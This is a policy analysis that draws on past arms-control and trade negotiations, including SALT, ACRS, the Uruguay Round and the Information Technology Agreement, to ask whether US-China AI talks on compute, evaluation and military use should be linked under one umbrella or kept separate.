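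A hotline could still prevent a crisis, even if it led to nothing else. The best example of a small US-China agreement on AI that may have grown is the 2024 agreement on human control, which covered only nuclear weapons. Bessent says Trump and Xi extended it to military decisions more generally in Shenzhen, but Beijing has not confirmed that. Progress in the technical talks would be easier to see if the two governments went from describing their safety tests to running the same test on the same model and comparing the results.

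## What the cases share, and what follows for compute, evaluation and military use

Both the ambitious and the modest proposals for AI talks borrow from a few earlier negotiations. The table compares those negotiations with the US-China AI talks and three trade negotiations.

| Talks | Parties and tracks | Link between subjects | Decision rule | Agreed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1969–72 | 2 parties; missiles and missile defence | Both subjects concluded together | Both governments | ABM Treaty, Interim Agreement | Limits on warheads per missile |
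| Nuclear and Space Talks, 1985–91 | 2 parties; 3 groups | Strict on Moscow's terms, then dropped in stages | Both governments | INF Treaty, START | Limits on space weapons |
| ACRS, 1992–95 | 15 regional delegations; 2 baskets | Strict | Consensus | Texts on practical measures, few of them used | Security centres, declaration of principles |
| Six-Party Talks, 2003–09 | 6 parties; 5 groups from 2007 | Groups advance alone, governments implement together | All six governments | Reactor shutdown in return for aid | Verification plan |
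| CCW talks on autonomous weapons, since 2013 | 128 parties; 1 expert group | None to other weapons, strict within the draft | Consensus | 11 principles, mandate to develop an instrument | Mandate for a binding protocol |
| UN cyber groups, 2019–21 | All UN members in one group, 25 in the other | None | Consensus in each group | Two reports | Binding rules |
| US-China AI talks, since 2024 | 2 parties; separate AI and trade channels | Shared leaders since 2026 | Both governments | Human control of nuclear use, incident channel | Chip controls, which Washington keeps off the agenda |
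| Uruguay Round, 1986–93 | About 125 parties; many groups | Strict | Consensus | The WTO and its trade agreements | An end to farm subsidies |
| Doha Round, from 2001 | 151 members by 2008; 7 groups | Strict, except for early agreements | Consensus | Trade facilitation | The full package |
| Information Technology Agreement, 1996–97 | 29 participants; 1 track | None | Participants with about 90% of trade must accept | No tariffs on listed products | No major subject |

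### Does an umbrella bring governments to the table?

Geneva is the best evidence that linking issues can get a reluctant state to take part, since Moscow returned to the missile talks once space was on the agenda. Egypt likewise accepted practical work in ACRS because the second basket gave it a place to raise Israel's nuclear weapons.

A wide agenda can also deter governments. The United States agreed to AI talks with China in 2026 with export controls off the agenda, and would probably have refused if Beijing had insisted on including them. In the 1980s, Brazil and India wanted talks on services kept separate from the rest of the Uruguay Round. Wolfe reports one account in which other governments wrote the single undertaking into the round's mandate to get around that demand.

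An umbrella therefore seems to help when the others are willing to discuss the absent government's main demand. Washington was prepared to talk about space in 1985, though it did not intend to concede anything. It is not prepared to talk to China about chips, so an umbrella that included compute might now have the opposite effect.

### Do agreements come after delinking?

The INF Treaty came about ten months after Moscow delinked it from space weapons, and START came 22 months after its own delinking. The order of events fits the claim, but governments are also more likely to delink a subject when talks on it are nearly finished. Negotiators had settled many of the INF numbers at Reykjavik, before the delinking.

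SALT I is a counter-example, since the two governments limited missile defences and missile launchers at the same time. The Uruguay Round is another, on a much larger scale. Some subjects, such as autonomous weapons in the CCW and regional security in the Six-Party Talks, made little progress even though no other subject was holding them back. Delinking removes one obstacle, but it does not help if governments disagree about the subject itself.

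It would even have done harm to the Six-Party Talks' exchange of fuel for nuclear steps.

### Does the most disputed subject decide the fate of the rest?

ACRS supports this claim most clearly, because the nuclear dispute between Egypt and Israel blocked crisis centres that several other governments wanted. Reykjavik also supports it, although the delay was shorter. Gorbachev's condition on missile defence held up the missile treaties until he decided that he wanted the treaties more.

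Governments can also save a package by accepting weaker terms on the hardest subject. In the Uruguay Round, the United States first demanded an end to farm subsidies but settled for far less. SALT I left out limits on the number of warheads each missile could carry.

A consensus rule can have the same effect without a formal link, as the UN's cyber experts found in 2017. Except for the Information Technology Agreement, every negotiation in the table with more than six parties used consensus, so it is very hard to separate the effect of linkage from the effect of the veto that consensus gives each party.

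### What the trade talks add

The Uruguay Round is the strongest evidence for strict linkage. Governments accepted the agreement creating the WTO and the 17 trade agreements in its annexes as a whole, an approach known as the single undertaking. Wolfe writes that the package made it difficult for any state to judge the result by one element. He also reports another account, in which American negotiators turned to this approach in 1990 because the previous round had ended in fragmentation and free-riding. He thinks the WTO still cannot succeed without it, because members accept obligations expecting gains and losses to even out across many subjects.

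The Doha Round had almost the same rule, and its members never agreed on the full package. Trade facilitation, which simplifies customs procedures, became an agreement only after members had loosened the link between subjects. It was one of four subjects that ministers had rejected in Cancún in 2003, and Third World Network reports that a 2011 meeting in Geneva shifted the focus away from the single undertaking. In 2022 members also split a single subject, fishing subsidies. They banned subsidies for illegal fishing and for fishing depleted stocks, but postponed a decision on most of the subsidies that encourage overfishing.

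The WTO declaration of 2001 kept improvements to the rules on settling disputes outside the Doha Round package from the start, so no other subject could hold them up. Yet the WTO's appeals body has been unable to function since 2019 because members cannot agree on new appointments, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

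The WTO ministerial meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 showed again how strict linkage can block agreement. Ministers agreed on a direction for reforming the organisation, but made formal adoption conditional on a deal about customs duties on digital trade. The United States wanted to ban these duties permanently, and several developing countries refused. Some developing countries also tied the length of the ban to the length of a moratorium on certain intellectual-property complaints. IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* records that ministers agreed on neither the ban nor the moratorium and sent the reform plan back to Geneva. McLoone (2026), in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*, reports that the WTO's General Council met for two days in October and still took no decision.

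This example is clearer than ACRS in one respect. Arab governments had several reasons to delay practical cooperation with Israel, whereas the trade ministers had already accepted a reform plan, and the condition they had attached to it stopped them.

The same conference also showed that a single member can block a proposal without attaching any condition to its veto. A group that now includes 129 members has negotiated an agreement to make investment easier and wants to add it to the WTO's rules. Chicken Farmers of Canada's *Geneva Watch* (2026) reports that 165 of the 166 members supported this and only India opposed it.

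Governments that go ahead without the others may then have to argue about the status of their agreement. Sixty-six WTO members adopted interim arrangements so that their agreement on electronic commerce could take effect before the whole WTO accepted it. In October the United States criticised the WTO's head for accepting the deposit of that agreement, while the European Union defended her right to do so, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). The WTO's chief economist, Staiger, writes in *After MC14* that members widely recognise that talks will increasingly move outside the organisation if it offers willing governments no way forward.

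### A threshold in place of a veto

The Information Technology Agreement did not need the consent of every WTO member and was not tied to a wider package of agreements. It removed tariffs on computers, semiconductors, semiconductor manufacturing equipment and many related goods. The WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996) lists 14 parties, counting the European Union as one, which together had well over 80 per cent of world trade in these products. They promised to start cutting tariffs if participants with approximately 90 per cent of the trade had accepted by 1 April 1997.

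The threshold limited free-riding. WTO members normally have to offer a tariff cut to every other member, so a country could stay out, keep its own tariffs and still sell its computers abroad duty-free. If 90 per cent of the trade was inside the agreement, the participants could tolerate the few countries that did this. By April they had approved 25 schedules of tariff cuts covering more than 92 per cent of the trade, according to the WTO's *Agreement on the Implementation of the Ministerial Declaration on Trade* (1997). The agreement later grew from 29 participants, counting EU countries separately, to 82, which account for about 97 per cent of the trade, according to the WTO's *Information Technology Agreement*.

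A training limit could use a similar threshold, based on shares of AI computing power instead of trade. The UN scientific panel's figures for the largest AI supercomputers put the United States' share at about 75 per cent and China's at about 15. A 90 per cent threshold would require both countries, which could just about meet it on their own. No small state could block the limit, and neither power would have to accept it before the other.

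The comparison does not hold for the remaining 10 per cent. A country outside the tariff agreement could take a little business from the participants, but a country outside a training limit might build the dangerous model that the limit was meant to prevent. Governments can use a threshold to decide when it is reasonable to start, but they would still have to bring in the remaining countries.

The tariff agreement also needed lists of products, much as a compute agreement would need a list of chips. Participants were supposed to meet periodically to consider whether new technology required changes. In December 2015, 19 years after the original agreement, they concluded a major expansion that added 201 products. A chip list that old would be useless, so experts would need the power to change it without reopening the treaty.

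If Wolfe is right that the agreement was left over from the Uruguay Round, that round's package may also have contributed to its success.

### Why ten cases cannot settle the cause

Historians write much more about talks that ended in a famous treaty or collapse than about talks that governments sensibly split into separate tracks and finished quietly, or talks that never opened because nobody could agree on an agenda. Linkage may therefore look more decisive in this table than it usually is.

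Governments also choose a structure with the subject in mind. If they insist on packages mainly when they expect hard bargaining, packages will fail more often even if the rule itself makes no difference. The opposite bias is also possible, since a government may agree to a package only when it expects to like the result.

The UN cyber talks come closest to an experiment. One group failed and two later succeeded, but the American president and the expert group's members had changed in between. Poast could estimate the effect of trade offers on alliances because he had data on some 300 negotiations, including failures. To estimate the effect of an overarching forum, someone would first have to compile a similar record of arms-control and technology talks.

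### Six considerations for centralising AI governance

Cihon and colleagues used the history of trade, climate and other international regimes to ask whether one institution should govern AI. They define centralisation as placing an issue under the authority of a single umbrella body, and treat it as a matter of degree. They argue that political power and efficiency favour centralisation, while slowness, brittleness and the difficulty of combining wide membership with strict rules count against it. The effects on forum shopping and policy coordination, they say, depend on how the institutions are designed.

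**Power.** Cihon and colleagues argue that a strong central body can shape decisions even outside its own field. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking WTO rules. The security talks offer little support for this argument, since every major power in the CCW has a veto. Cihon and colleagues anticipate the problem, noting that the WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had American support and may simply have been a way to exercise American power.

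**Efficiency.** Separate institutions duplicate staff, meetings and reports, and the burden falls hardest on poor countries and civil society. The UN cyber talks are consistent with this, since small missions had to follow two groups. This burden is a good reason to use one forum at the United Nations, but it hardly matters to the United States and China, which can easily staff many channels.

**Slowness and brittleness.** In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to cut tariffs by 26 per cent, while the 125 parties to the Uruguay Round took 91 months to cut them by 38 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair because the later round also covered services and intellectual property. The cluster munition talks, which took 15 months outside the CCW, are better evidence that leaving a large forum can save time. But size does not explain every delay, since the United States and the Soviet Union alone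 took six years to finish START.

Cihon and colleagues use "brittleness" to mean that a central body may adapt badly or fall under the influence of a powerful interest, and that its failure does more damage because it handles many issues. A decentralised system fails completely only if all its institutions fail at once. The cases support this point more strongly than any other on the list. All five North Korean groups ended when one government walked out. The UN cyber talks recovered from the failure of 2017 because the General Assembly could set up new groups.

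**Breadth against depth.** Cihon and colleagues say negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that an American president could join without a Senate vote. The landmine treaty imposes a complete ban, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined. Governments face this trade-off between wide membership and strong terms in separate forums as well as in a single one, as the military AI summits showed.

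**Forum shopping.** Rich countries moved the rules on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Supporters of the landmine ban also changed forums and got the treaty they wanted. Russia gained much less from opening a second cyber group. These cases don't settle whether forum shopping helps or harms governance, and Cihon and colleagues also leave the question open.

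**Coordination.** From 1987, the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons. These are powerful greenhouse gases, so they created a problem for climate negotiators that governments took decades to correct. The two cyber groups, by contrast, produced compatible reports, and a single mechanism then replaced them. But they were writing general norms, and each group's rules would have kept working if the other group had failed.

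Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be useful, but that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. They suggest a modular structure, and monitoring whether separate institutions contradict each other, work together and fill gaps. Compute and evaluation look like a coherent set of issues. Military use overlaps with them at one important point, and a design has to address that overlap.

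### Three groups under one loose umbrella

Suppose the United States and China open talks under a common mandate, with the same two officials overseeing groups on compute, evaluation and military use. Any group could conclude an agreement without waiting for the others. An agreement would be delayed only if it could not work without a rule that another group was writing, and a government that wanted the delay would have to name that rule. This reverses Gromyko's 1985 procedure, under which agreements normally had to wait for the other groups.

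| Rule | Group | What it needs from another group |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Military | Nothing |
| Notice of serious incidents | Evaluation | Nothing, though military staff need to know whom to contact |
| Common test methods | Evaluation | Nothing |
| Register of civilian chips | Compute | Nothing |
| Duty to test every large model | Evaluation | Records of chips or training runs, to find the models |
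| Limit on training runs | Compute | A rule for military data centres, and test results for later revisions |

Human control of nuclear use is the easiest issue to separate because the United States and China already published a commitment to it in 2024. The broader understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen is a weaker starting point because, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included it.

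Governments can also start with incident notification. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements from September, which both list the incident channel separately from the dialogue. The two governments could therefore open the channel even if the dialogue produced nothing else.

The limit on training runs is the hardest to separate, because governments will want to keep foreign inspectors out of military data centres. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A military site with 10,000 H100 chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations per second, could complete a run of that size in 28 hours, or in a little over two days at half speed. The site could have only about 63 chips if the run were to take at least a year at half speed. An exemption large enough to be useful to an army would therefore make the limit largely ineffective.

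A narrower exemption might work. Armed forces could keep secret what they do with finished models, while inspectors checked only that large military clusters were not training new ones. Inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary use without learning what the models are used for, which is a hard technical problem. The compute group should write this clause, with defence officials taking part, so that a dispute over drones or targeting in the military group does not delay it.

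Until the compute group agrees on records, the duty to test every large model has a similar gap, because it would reach only the models that are disclosed. Testing those would still be worthwhile, since criminals are more likely to use a released model than a secret one, but the governments should not claim that the duty covers every model.

### When the compute group stalls

The most likely outcome after a year of such talks is probably that the military group has a text on nuclear use, the evaluation group has agreed on incident notice and common tests, and the compute group is stuck on chip controls and inspections. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the US-China relationship could accommodate.

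| | Strict linkage | Loose umbrella | Separate talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use, incident notice and common tests | Wait for compute | Take effect | Take effect |
| Duty to test every large model | Waits for compute | Begins with disclosed models, and the rest waits for records | May take effect with no way to find hidden models |
| Limit on training runs | None | None | None |
| Pressure to settle compute | High, if the government that is blocking wants the other texts | Moderate, since the leaders can trade across groups | Low, unless the leaders step in |

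Strict linkage would be worth the delay only if it won a concession on compute, with China admitting inspectors or the United States relaxing its chip controls to get the finished texts. Neither seems likely, because both governments gain from incident notice and human control of nuclear weapons, so either would hurt itself by holding them back. During the delay, an AI agent might break into a hospital network, and the two governments would be unable to use the notice procedure they had already agreed on.

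The early agreements may well use up goodwill and political attention, and nobody may return to compute once leaders have something to announce, as defenders of package deals would argue. Saving a different benefit for the compute agreement would be a better remedy than delaying the incident channel. It could be access to shared computing or some relief from export controls, which at least one side wants badly and the other can withhold at little risk.

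If governments want only the rules that can stand alone, separate talks would work about as well as the loose umbrella. The umbrella becomes useful when they also want to limit training or test every large model, because someone then has to notice if a military exemption has made the compute limit ineffective, or if testers have no way to find the models. Separate teams could exchange liaison officers to catch such problems, but those officers could not make another delegation change its text.

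Shared leadership also makes an umbrella vulnerable, since a quarrel over tariffs or chips could stop all three groups at once. Some recent evidence suggests that subgroups can keep working during a quarrel. American and Chinese officials held their first farm-trade talks in Beijing on 23 and 24 November 2026, a week after Washington tightened its chip rules, according to *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (News, 2026). But farm sales are a much easier subject than data-centre inspections, and both governments wanted them to continue. To reduce the risk, the AI groups could have their own calendars, and the incident channel's staff could have standing permission to send and answer warnings when the leaders are not speaking.
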